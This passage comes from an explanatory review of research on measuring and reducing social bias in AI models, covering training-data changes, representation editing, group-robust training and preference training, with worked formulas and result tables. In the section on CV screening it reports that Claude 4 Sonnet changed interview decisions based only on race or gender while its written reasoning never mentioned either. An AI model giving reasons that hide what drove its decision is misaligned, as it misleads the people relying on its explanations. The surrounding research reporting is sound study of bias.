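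Testing a remedy for bias in pre-training requires training a new model each time, which takes a lot of computing. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, reduced the computing needed by using a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. Each run took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, a widely used older language model. When they applied existing debiasing methods to both models, the small one responded much as BERT did.

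The researchers first balanced the text by gender. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender reversed, such as "she fixed the engine" for "he fixed the engine". If "nurse" appeared with "she" 85 times and with "he" 15 times, it now appears 100 times with each. The model trained on this text had clearly lower bias and nearly the same language ability after enough training. A control model, trained on text with the same number of randomly chosen duplicates, had only slightly less bias. The balance must therefore have caused most of the improvement, which is stronger evidence for the role of co-occurrence than a correlation.

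The researchers then targeted the 3.39% of sentences that automatic classifiers had marked as toxic or hateful. Deleting them significantly reduced bias but slightly weakened language ability. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences weakened language ability by a similar amount without reducing bias as much. Having a larger language model rewrite the toxic sentences reduced bias surprisingly little, possibly because the rewritten text contained that model's own biases.

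The most successful method used a language model to randomly swap references to race as well as gender throughout the text. It reduced bias more than the gender copies did and slightly improved language ability.

These experiments show that changing pre-training text can work, at least in a small model and on the same kind of sentence-pair test that Yahia and colleagues used. The model was not capable enough for realistic tasks, so Trhlik and colleagues recommend it for finding promising methods to try on larger models. Swapping words can't supply information about people whom the text never describes.

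Some developers may prefer to remove only the worst material. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes a pipeline that finds sentences mentioning a social group, assesses possible stereotypes in more detail, and filters out particularly strong ones. This is more precise than deleting every page that contains a forbidden word.

Filtering toxic text out of training data, however, may make a model's toxicity harder to reduce later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a one-billion-parameter model on filtered web text mixed with varying amounts of posts from the forum 4chan, from none to 25% of the total. Models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic output. But when the researchers adjusted the models' internal representations to discourage toxicity, models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than the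 one trained on none.

The researchers' explanation is that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing it damages other abilities. With more examples, the representation becomes more distinct and easier to change. The benefit has a limit, and they don't recommend training on 25% toxic data.

This is consistent with the BabyLM result, because Trhlik and colleagues measured bias in a model that nobody had corrected afterwards. The two studies also measured different things, and a model that avoids abusive language can still assume that engineers are men. Developers have good reason to filter toxic text if they plan no later correction, but those who do plan it have reason to compare the finished models, since the one trained on filtered text may not be better.

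### When a model exceeds the skew of its data

A model can also be more skewed than its training text, an effect researchers call amplification. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in the first OLMo 7B and its training text, Dolma. They sampled up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted how often the occupation appeared in the same sentence as male and female words. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words. They then used three versions of the model to generate more than three million texts about the same occupations.

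Their score is the average distance from an even split between men and women:

score = average over occupations of |share of women − 0.5|

| | Score | Equivalent split |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 0.25 | 75% to 25% |
| Pre-trained model | 0.35 | 85% to 15% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.21 | 71% to 29% |
| Finished assistant | 0.25 | 75% to 25% |

The finished assistant has the same score as the training text because the score ignores the direction of the skew. The text mentioned too few women, while the assistant included more women than men in most occupations.

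The way a program chooses words from a model's probabilities can amplify bias. If "he" has a probability of 75% and the program always picks the most likely word, it will write "he" every time. This can't be the main cause of the amplification here, because the pre-trained model's results hardly changed when words were chosen by different methods, including one that followed the model's probabilities exactly.

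Some of the increase may come from how it was measured. Thaler and colleagues discarded any generated text that contained both male and female words, but did not apply this rule to whole documents in the training data. Removing mixed texts could make the model's output look more one-sided. Amplification is not inevitable, since GPT-NeoX reproduced the proportions of countries in its training text quite closely.

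### Training on model-written text

Bias amplification could build up if models learn from text that other models wrote. This sometimes happens by accident as such text spreads on the web, but developers also deliberately use one model, the teacher, to write training examples for another, the student. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the student can acquire a "caricatured version of the teacher's social biases", and that each further round compounds the problem.

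Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this loop with a model of 0.5 billion parameters. They first trained it on 27,752 biographies written by people, with equal numbers from 28 professions. For five rounds, the model then wrote new biographies and was trained on them. In one version, it continued the openings of real biographies, so it wrote about half of the text. In the other, it was given three real examples and wrote a whole biography.

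To measure bias, the researchers asked the model to identify people's professions from real biographies it had not seen. They calculated the equal opportunity gap between men and women for each profession, squared the gaps and averaged them. The table also gives the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25%.

| Round | Bias, continued biographies | MMLU | Bias, whole biographies | MMLU |
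|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.18 | 42.1% | 13.18 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.84 | 42.0% | 16.36 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.37 | 39.5% | 18.82 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.90 | 35.5% | 15.64 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.37 | 33.8% | 13.93 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.38 | 32.1% | 13.45 | 24.6% |

When the model continued real biographies, its bias score rose from 13.18 to 19.38. In line with existing stereotypes, it became relatively better at recognising nurses who were women and professors who were men. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, fell from 16.07 to 10.55, but this improvement is misleading because the researchers measured it on each round's training text, which the model had partly written.

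Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias increases before a model's general abilities seriously decline. The first round supports this, since bias rose in both versions while MMLU accuracy fell by less than two points. The later rounds support it less clearly. By round five, the model that continued biographies had lost ten points on MMLU, and the model that wrote whole biographies did no better than guessing. The second model's bias score had also fallen almost to where it started, probably because the model had become worse at recognising professions in general.

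In another experiment, the researchers started each round from the same model and changed only the training text. The score for continued biographies still rose, to 17.92, while MMLU accuracy fell only to 39.1%. This suggests that the model-written text was a source of the bias, and that repeatedly training the same model made the damage worse.

Real training data usually mixes model-written text with a lot of human writing. Earlier research found that keeping enough human text can prevent or reduce the general loss of quality, but Proskurina and colleagues did not test whether doing so also stops bias from growing.

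## Removing a bias from a model's internal representations

Changing the training text means training a new model, which few developers can afford. Developers can instead edit a finished model's internal representations so that the model has less information about gender or race to use. Most methods assume that a concept such as gender lies along a direction in the model's internal space.

### A direction for gender

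A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that work like coordinates. Subtracting one word's vector from another's gives the direction from the first word to the second. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied an embedding of Google News text with 300 numbers per word. The difference between "man" and "woman" was close to the difference between "king" and "queen", but also to the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker".

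A single pair of words is an unreliable guide, because "man" can also mean humanity or be a verb. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took the differences for ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and calculated the one direction that explained most of the variation among them. They then removed this direction from words that ought to be neutral. If w is a word's vector and g is the gender direction, both of length 1, the formula is:

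new w = (w − (w·g)g) / length of (w − (w·g)g)

The term w·g is the word's position along the gender direction. Subtracting (w·g)g sets that position to zero, and the division restores the vector's length to 1.

Removing one concept from an embedding can merge two others if the same direction also carried the difference between them. Suppose a toy embedding has two numbers per word, with gender along the first axis, "softball" at (0.8, 0.6) and "football" at (−0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is 0.8 × (−0.8) + 0.6 × 0.6, or −0.28, so their vectors are quite different. Projection removes gender by setting the first number to zero, which turns both words into (0, 0.6), and rescaling turns both into (0, 1). Their similarity is now 1, and a program using the embedding can no longer tell the two sports apart.

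Projection is unlikely to merge two words completely when each word's vector has 300 numbers. Across 327 occupations, the average cosine similarity to the gender direction, ignoring its sign, was 0.08. For an occupation at that average, projection removes only 0.08², or 0.64%, of the vector's squared length.

Bolukbasi and colleagues did not remove gender from words such as "queen" and "brother", since it is part of their meaning. An optional step makes each neutral word equally similar to both words in a gendered pair, so that "babysit" is as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother". This step can remove useful distinctions, because "to grandfather a regulation" has a meaning that "grandmother" lacks. In tests with crowdworkers and standard benchmarks, the method significantly reduced gender bias while keeping the embedding useful.

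### Gonen and Goldberg's objection

Gender can also affect how close two neutral words are to each other, which Bolukbasi and colleagues called indirect bias. In the original embedding, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they estimated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much of this bias remained after debiasing.

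"Lipstick on a Pig" (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues and a later one by Zhao and colleagues, which trains an embedding to concentrate gender information in one number that developers can then drop. In the first test, a program sorted the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender bias into two clusters without being given the direction of each word's bias, male or female. In the second, a nonlinear classifier was trained on 1,000 biased words and predicted the original direction of 4,000 others. Random guessing would score 50% on both tests.

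| Method and test | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues, clusters | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues, classifier | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Zhao and colleagues, clusters | 100% | 85.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues, classifier | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Most words kept their old neighbours after projection. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". This is partly because the removed component was small. If two occupations each have a position of 0.08 along the gender direction and a similarity of 0.5, projection lowers their similarity only to 0.497.

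The figures probably overstate the remaining prejudice. The most biased words included "breastfeeding" and "bra" on one side and "teammates" and "training camp" on the other, and sports terms would cluster even in text without stereotypes. The objection still matters in practice, because a hiring model trained on biased decisions could learn to favour words typical of men's CVs, as Amazon's recruiting tool did, even if none of those words is closer to "he" than to "she".

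### What LEACE guarantees

Later researchers set a stricter test by asking whether any classifier of a given type could still recover the concept. *LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and five co-authors, addresses linear classifiers, which multiply each number in a vector by a fixed weight and add up the results. It proves that these classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average vector.

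The proof uses the fact that a linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average vector. With a convex loss, the usual kind for training such classifiers, variation around that average cannot lower the expected loss. The classifier therefore can't do better than it would if every person were replaced by their group's average. If the averages are equal, that replacement leaves nothing to distinguish the groups.

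The method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal with this formula:

edited x = x − W⁺PW(x − average of x)

W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, P selects the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes the concept. With two groups, LEACE removes only one direction. It makes the smallest average squared change to the data of any edit of this general form that achieves the guarantee.

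Groups with equal averages can still differ in ways that reveal a lot about group membership. Suppose half of Group A has the value 1, the other half has 3, and everyone in Group B has 2. Both groups average 2, but the rule "2 means Group B" identifies everyone correctly. If the groups were the same size, a cut-off at 2.5 would also classify 75% of people correctly. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the training loss and not the share of correct answers. A neural network can learn nonlinear rules, so its later layers might recover what LEACE hid from a linear classifier. *LEACE* partly addresses this by editing every layer in turn.

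*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two more gaps. The guarantee holds only for the data used to calculate the edit, so new data may still reveal the concept. It also applies to each group as a whole, not to people within it with the same qualifications or diagnosis. The following invented scores could come from a hiring model after such an edit.

| | Group A | Group B |
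|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 80 people, score 10 | 20 people, score 16 |
| Unqualified applicants | 20 people, score 0 | 80 people, score 6 |
| Average score | 8 | 8 |

The averages are equal, as LEACE requires, but members of Group A score six points lower than equally qualified members of Group B. With a cut-off of 12, the employer would hire all the qualified people in Group B and nobody from Group A. An edit that equalises group averages can therefore leave a large equal opportunity gap.

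He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when group membership is statistically associated with the outcome. If an edit blocks linear recovery of the group both overall and among people with the same outcome, it also destroys all linear information about the outcome. They tested LEACE on four image models with 85 pairs of attributes from a collection of celebrity photographs. In all four models, the attribute that LEACE had erased was still detectable among images with the same value of the other attribute.

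A proposed version of LEACE removes the differences between groups only among people with the same outcome. On chest X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with the original method. But developers need labels for both the group and the outcome to use it, and by design it leaves in place whatever can be inferred about group membership from the outcome itself.

### Rotating instead of projecting

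Projection can also strengthen biases that nobody meant to change. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *WRING Out the Bias*, study this in CLIP models, which place images and text in a shared space so that a search for "a photo of a dog" finds images with similar vectors. They define a query's bias between two groups as the difference in its similarity to each:

bias = cosine(query, group 1) − cosine(query, group 2)

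Projection shortens the query's vector. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so whatever remains now counts for more. If another concept is at right angles to the one removed, its bias is multiplied by:

original length / remaining length

If a query has length 1 and removing a concept leaves a part of length 0.8, every bias at right angles to that concept grows by a factor of 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. If a bias overlaps with the removed concept, a second term in the formula can increase or reduce the effect.

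Their alternative, WRING (Weighted Rotational DebiasING), puts back the length that projection removes:

new v = v − Pv + (length of Pv) × w

Here v is the query's vector and Pv is the part of it that lies in the space of the unwanted concept. The researchers find that space by averaging the vectors of labelled images for each group, such as photographs taken indoors and outdoors. The vector w has length 1, lies in the same space and is equally similar to every group. WRING therefore turns the query until it is equally similar to every group, without shortening it.

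In this example, a query about dogs leans towards indoor photographs and Labradors, and the four group directions are at right angles.

| Similarity to | Indoors | Outdoors | Labrador | Pit bull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original query | 0.60 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| After projection | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| After WRING | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0 |

Both methods remove the bias towards indoor photographs, but projection increases the bias towards Labradors from 0.80 to 1.00, while WRING leaves it alone.

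Experiments with search results are more informative than the formula, because multiplying all of a query's similarities by the same number leaves the order of the results unchanged. Gerych and colleagues ran searches such as "attractive" or "intelligent" on photographs of people, and similar ones on photographs of dogs. They measured bias by how far a group's share of the top results differed from its share of the collection. Each time, they corrected one bias, such as gender, and checked another, such as race.

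| CLIP model | Target bias before | After projection | After WRING | Change in the other bias, projection | Change in the other bias, WRING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 0.167 | 0.048 | 0.048 | +26.7% | +0.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.135 | 0.047 | 0.045 | +20.8% | −1.5% |
| ViT-L/14, trained on LAION-2B | 0.145 | 0.040 | 0.044 | +5.3% | +1.6% |

WRING reduced the target bias about as much as projection did, with much smaller side effects. Both methods needed labelled images to work well. When the group directions came from text descriptions instead, neither method reduced the target bias much, and in two of the three models the bias rose slightly.

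A separate test of hair-colour prediction was less favourable to WRING. Correcting for gender with WRING narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women from 17.0 points to 9.2, while projection narrowed it to 11.9. But the accuracy gap between skin tones grew from 5.3 points to 8.9 with WRING and only to 6.4 with projection. WRING also reduced accuracy in some clothing searches. In one model, correcting for colour lowered the accuracy of searches for tops from 81% to 63%.

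MIT News' *Solving the “Whac-a-mole dilemma”* reports that the method is largely limited to CLIP models for now. Gerych says the next step is to extend it to generative language models like ChatGPT.

### Editing language models that screen CVs

Other researchers have edited generative language models. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview candidates whose CVs differed only in signs of race or gender, such as names. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In simple prompts, that instruction alone reduced the bias to nearly zero.

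The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates now differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The direction was the same in commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and in open ones. Mistral Small's preference for Black candidates rose from 2 percentage points to 11.

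University of Washington researchers found the opposite when three other language models ranked résumés, so a developer can't assume which group a model will favour. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description of its culture had caused the bias, but removing them made little difference. The models' written reasoning did not explain the bias either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the candidate's race or gender changed, and it never mentioned either as a reason.

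To correct the open models, Karvonen and Marks calculated the average internal representation for each group at every layer, using a separate set of artificial examples. The difference between the averages, rescaled so that no single number dominated, gave a direction u for race and another for gender. They then moved every representation v to the midpoint b between the two groups:

new v = v − (v·u − b)u

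Suppose the averages for Black and White candidates along the race direction are 2 and 8. The midpoint is 5, so the edit moves a representation at 7 to 5. Ordinary projection would move it to 0, a value the rest of the network may rarely receive. In early tests, setting the position to 0 left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit reduced the bias to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network, which would still be visible if names were removed from the CV. Scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points in three models and by 3.7 points in Gemma-3 12B.

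These results are encouraging because the directions came from artificial examples and still worked on real CVs. But the prompts usually lacked a detailed job description, and the study compared only Black candidates with White candidates and men with women. It did not test whether the edit changed how the models treated other groups, such as older or disabled applicants. Employers that use a commercial model usually lack the access needed to make such an edit.

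### Attributing bias to single neurons

A neuron is a single number in a model's internal representation, so changing a few neurons could be more selective than removing a direction that involves all of them. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) first search for words that lead a model to assign a person to a particular group. They have the model complete sentences such as "The gender of this gentle person is …" and calculate the entropy of its answers, a measure of uncertainty. A 50–50 split between male and female has an entropy of 0.69, while a 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.33. The words that produce the lowest entropy are the strongest cues. For gender in Llama 3.1, they included "gentle", "nurturing" and "cheerleader".

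The researchers then score neurons in two ways. In the forward method, the model predicts the group from a cue. The researchers raise a neuron from zero to its normal value in small steps and add up how much the model's certainty about the group grows. In the backward method, the model predicts a cue word from the group, and the researchers look for neurons that make its answers differ between groups. Causal tracing, by contrast, restores whole representations to see which of them matter.

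Finally, Lin and colleagues fix the highest-scoring neurons at a constant value, so that these neurons no longer respond to the text. They do this just before the model calculates word probabilities, because later layers can transform or suppress a change made earlier. In tests on three language models, the method reduced bias while largely preserving performance. It required no further training or changes to the prompt.

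An edit at this point can change which words the model chooses, but it leaves the stereotype in the earlier layers. The result also depends on the list of cues. A neuron that links "gentle" to women may not affect a hiring decision, and it may also help the model process sentences unrelated to gender.

### The "No Free Lunch" study

Most of this research tests a method only on the bias it targets. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) also checked the effect on other biases. They applied four techniques to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral. They used each technique separately against gender, race, religion and profession bias, for a total of 160 experiments. Testing every edited model on all four types of bias brought the total to 640 evaluations.

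The tests came from StereoSet. The last column of the table shows how often each technique lowered the stereotype score for the bias it targeted.

| Technique | What it does | Lower stereotype score |
|---|---|---|
| Logit steering | Projects out the bias direction at the next-to-last layer | 35% |
| Activation patching | Does the same at the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Prompt debiasing | Tells the model to avoid the stereotype and gives examples | 45% |
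| BiasEdit | Changes some of the model's parameters | 72.5% |

StereoSet's overall score, which combines fairness with language ability, improved significantly for the targeted bias in only 20.6% of Chand and colleagues' experiments. For untargeted biases, it worsened significantly in 31.5% of evaluations. Attempts to reduce bias about professions lowered the overall score for professions by an average of 3.16 points. Attempts to reduce racial bias lowered the score for race by 1.70 points and for professions by 3.20.

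A model's overall score can fall without the model becoming more prejudiced. If an edit lowers the language score from 90 to 86 and leaves the stereotype score at 60, the overall score falls from 72 to 68.8, which is about the average drop for professions. Some of the damage was clearly of this kind, since language scores fell in seven of the ten models. But Chand and colleagues also looked at the stereotype score separately and found many cases where it fell for the targeted bias and rose for another.

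The figures for religion are especially uncertain because they come from only 78 test items, so a single changed answer moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points. BiasEdit's success rate may be too high because the researchers trained and tested it on examples from the same benchmark, StereoSet. StereoSet also has known faults, including unclear items and stereotypes specific to English-speaking countries. Even so, the study is good evidence that developers should measure more than the bias they set out to correct.

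### Whether WRING avoids the trade-off

WRING, which replaces projection with rotation, addresses at most part of the "No Free Lunch" result. Only two of the four techniques use projection, so this change could not prevent the side effects of the other two, prompt debiasing and BiasEdit.

The two papers also make different assumptions about how concepts relate. WRING is guaranteed to leave another bias unchanged only when the two concepts are at right angles. Concepts were nearly at right angles in the race, gender and dog photographs, where their average similarity was below 0.03. The average was 0.23 in a fourth collection, of fashion products, but the breakdown of side effects by collection omits it.

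Chand and colleagues, by contrast, attribute the side effects to overlapping concepts. In their view, a model trained on Western text learns about religion together with gender roles, ethnicity and jobs, so a change to one affects the others. If they are right, WRING offers no guarantee for language models. However, they inferred the overlap from the side effects and did not measure the angles between the concepts. Projection itself could instead cause some of the harm, and rotation might avoid that harm.

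Researchers could separate these explanations by measuring the angles between the four bias directions in the same ten models, then repeating the logit steering and activation patching tests with rotation instead of projection. If the side effects disappeared, projection would be the likely cause. If they remained mainly between concepts with similar directions, overlap between the directions would be the better explanation, and developers would have to decide which biases to correct together.

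## Correcting a model by further training, instructions or adjusted outputs

Editing internal representations works only if a developer can find the direction or neurons that carry a bias. Developers who can't find them, or whose edits affect other biases too much, can train the model further, give it instructions or change how they use its outputs. These methods range from further training, which can change every parameter in the model, to adjusting outputs, which changes none.

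### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training lowers the average loss, so a small group has little influence on the result. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead lowers the loss of whichever group has the highest one:

training objective = the largest, over all groups, of (average loss in the group)

In the earlier two-rule example, ordinary training selects rule A when the minority is 5% of the data, even though A is right for only 60% of the minority. Rule B is right for at least 85% of each group, so group DRO selects B whatever the minority's share of the data. The algorithm does this by repeatedly giving more weight to examples from the groups with the highest losses.

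Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested the method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The task was to tell blond hair from dark hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men, so a model could do well by treating a male face as evidence of dark hair. With ordinary training, accuracy was 94.8% overall and 41.1% for the group with the lowest accuracy.

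Group DRO at first produced the same 41.1%. Both models had fitted the training photographs almost perfectly, so no group had any loss left to reduce, and they made mistakes only on new photographs. The researchers then stopped training early, before the models could memorise the data. This time Group DRO reached 88.3% for the worst-served group, compared with 25.0% for ordinary training stopped early. Its overall accuracy was 91.8%, three points below the original model's.

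Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, but not for the people the model later judges. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) points out that these labels can be expensive, noisy or missing. Some methods train without them by giving extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong, but developers usually still need some group labels to choose the settings.

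Group DRO also treats the recorded outcomes as correct. If managers wrongly rejected qualified women, and the model fitted those decisions badly, group DRO would train it to reproduce them more closely.

### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes a method that needs much less computation. The earlier layers of an image classifier turn a picture into features, and the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers train a model in the ordinary way, then replace its last layer with a new one trained on a small dataset in which every group is equally common.

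Suppose a network that separates waterbirds from landbirds calculates two features. One is +1 if the bird looks like a waterbird and −1 if it doesn't, and the other is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. Most waterbirds in the training data appear on water, so the last layer learns this formula, where a positive score means "waterbird":

score = 1 × bird + 3 × background

A waterbird on land scores 1 − 3, or −2, so the model misclassifies it. Training the last layer on balanced data might change the weights to 3 and 0, and the same bird would then score 3. But if the network had calculated only the background feature, the last layer would receive the same input for a waterbird on land as for a landbird on land, and no choice of weights could separate them.

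Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a model that relies on a misleading feature has often learned the useful one too. They trained a model on bird photographs in which 95% of backgrounds matched the bird, and its accuracy for the group it classified least accurately was 73.8%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same model scored 93.7%. A model trained only on matching backgrounds went from 38.4% to 94%. Both had evidently learned to recognise the birds but relied too much on the backgrounds. Earlier training on a large general collection of photographs had helped both models, but the researchers found similar results on other data without it.

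The table compares three ways of training. In the comment task, a model decides whether an online comment is toxic, and the groups depend on whether the comment mentions, for example, women, Muslims or Black people. The first figure is the lowest accuracy for any group, and the figure in brackets is the average accuracy.

| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
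| Birds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) | 92.9% (94.2%) |
| Hair colour | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

Retraining the last layer did about as well as group DRO and needed group labels only for a small extra dataset. Both methods lowered average accuracy by a few points.

The researchers tested the method's limits on joined pairs of images, with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or a truck. When the digit matched the vehicle in every training image, the model relied entirely on the digit, and the vehicle was hard to recover from the model's features. When only 1% of the training images broke this pattern, the vehicle could be recovered almost as well as from a model trained on vehicles alone.

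How much a new last layer helps a group missing from the training data depends on what its members share with everyone else. If a skin classifier trained on light skin has learned a sign of cancer that looks the same on dark skin, a new last layer can give that sign more weight. If some cancers look different on dark skin and the training data contained no examples of them, the developer has to collect images and retrain more of the network.

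Later results are less impressive. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the method on medical data and found that it could help the worst-served group but remained susceptible to misleading correlations. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), fine-tuning with group DRO raised accuracy for the worst-served group in CelebA from 39.6% to 47.0%, and retraining the last layer raised it further. The improvement from group DRO was far smaller than in the original study, so a developer can't assume that published gains will carry over to a different set-up.

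### Fine-tuning on matched pairs

People use language models for so many tasks that developers seldom have a fixed list of groups and correct answers to balance. Developers can instead use counterfactual fine-tuning, in which they write two versions of a text that ought to receive the same response and train the model to treat them alike.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tried it on dialect. They used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues, each in African American English and Standard American English. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. Sometimes a model saw one tweet at a time, and sometimes it saw both versions together, as it might when ranking job candidates. The researchers measured the effect of dialect on each trait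 with Cohen's d:

d = average difference in score within pairs / standard deviation of those differences

If the standard version scores 0.3 points higher on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, d is 0.6, a medium effect. When the models were given one tweet at a time, d for articulateness was between 0.59 and 0.69. Giving them both versions together generally increased the bias, and raised DeepSeek-V3's average effect by 52%. Labelling the dialects in the prompt often increased it further.

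To correct the bias, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard-dialect version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the effect of dialect shrank for about half of the traits and grew for several others. When it compared tweets, the effect shrank for four traits, including rudeness and aggression, and grew for the other eight, including intelligence and laziness, though most of these changes were small.

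The paper's introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the traits that improved, but its results section reports that the effect on both grew. The main finding does not depend on which is correct, because neither account shows a consistent improvement in side-by-side comparisons.

One likely reason is that the training target came from tweets rated one at a time, so the model was never trained to compare two dialects. Developers who plan to use a model for ranking should probably include rankings in both the training and the test. The researchers fine-tuned only one fairly small model, so a larger one might generalise better. They also tried telling the models to be fair, which sometimes reduced the bias more than fine-tuning did, but the results varied with the wording and from run to run.

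### What preference training learns from its raters

In preference training, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely. Preference training is a common part of alignment, the post-training meant to make a model's behaviour match human values.

Preference training can add bias if the raters share one. *BA-DPO* (2026) explains that the standard method treats every choice as evidence of quality, so shared biases don't average out. In one test, a model that had given each demographic marker the same probability gave the favoured one a probability of 0.96 after training.

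The paper's remedy is to estimate the raters' bias separately. Preference training usually assumes that the chance of choosing answer 1 over answer 2 follows an S-shaped curve:

P(choose 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = quality of answer 1 − quality of answer 2

If raters choose answers signed with a man's name 73% of the time, the difference in score between the two answers, x, is about 1, and the model learns that a man's name makes an answer better. *BA-DPO* adds a separate term for the raters' bias to x. If the answers are equally good, this term can account for the whole difference. But the developer has to name the attribute that raters are biased about in advance, so the method can't correct a bias the developer didn't anticipate.

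### "Aligned but Blind"

Alignment can also make a stereotype stronger on tests where race is not obvious. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, using 9,232 prompts. Some prompts asked directly how far the model agreed that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". Others only asked it to pair the words. An unbiased model would reject the direct statement every time and pair the words at random, following the stereotype in 50% of cases.

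Alignment reduced agreement with the direct statements from 49.6% to 8.1%. But when the models paired words, the share of answers linking "black" with weapons, guilt or negative words rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

Sun and colleagues suspected that the aligned model interpreted "black" and "white" as colours. When they replaced these words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, which make race clearer, the share fell to 38.5%. When they stated that the words were colours, the share was 93.6%, almost the same as before.

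In the smaller Llama 3 8B, the researchers then took the model's internal representation of "black" or "white" from a word-pairing prompt and inserted it into a question asking whether a hidden word meant race or colour. In the aligned model, this made "colour" more likely relative to "race", while inserting representations of names made "race" more likely. In the model before alignment, neither meaning was much more likely than the other. Their explanation is that a model has to recognise that a prompt concerns race before its safety training takes effect.

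If so, making the model more aware of race should reduce the bias. In the aligned 8B model, which followed the stereotype in 97.3% of word pairings, they tested this in two ways:

- **Steering.** They replaced the model's representations of "black" and "white" with ones taken from the phrase "Race: black and white". The figure fell to 71.2%. The change worked best in the early layers and did little after layer 18.
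- **Fine-tuning.** They trained the model on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" clearly referred to people. The figure fell to 42.4%.

Fine-tuning only the early layers worked as well as fine-tuning all of them and did less damage. Afterwards, the model failed to give a clear answer in 3.7% of cases where it had enough information, compared with 16.8% after fine-tuning every layer and 0.7% for the original model. Early-layer fine-tuning also reduced the model's bias on the question-answering test BBQ from 46.5% to 26.4%.

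Karvonen and Marks reduced bias in hiring by removing information about race, while this study reduced bias by adding such information. The two results are compatible because a model rating a CV doesn't need to know the applicant's race, but a model about to link "black" with "guilty" may need to recognise how a reader could understand the pairing.

The study's main weakness is the ambiguity it relies on. If the model interprets "black" as a colour, pairing it with "guilty" may reflect old associations with darkness more than beliefs about people. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. That standard is reasonable for text that people will read, but the results are weak evidence of how the model would treat a job applicant called DeShawn. The study also covered only Llama 3 models and one pair of ambiguous words. "Woman" has no comparable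 second meaning, so the explanation may not apply to gender.

### Whether alignment leaves stereotypes in place

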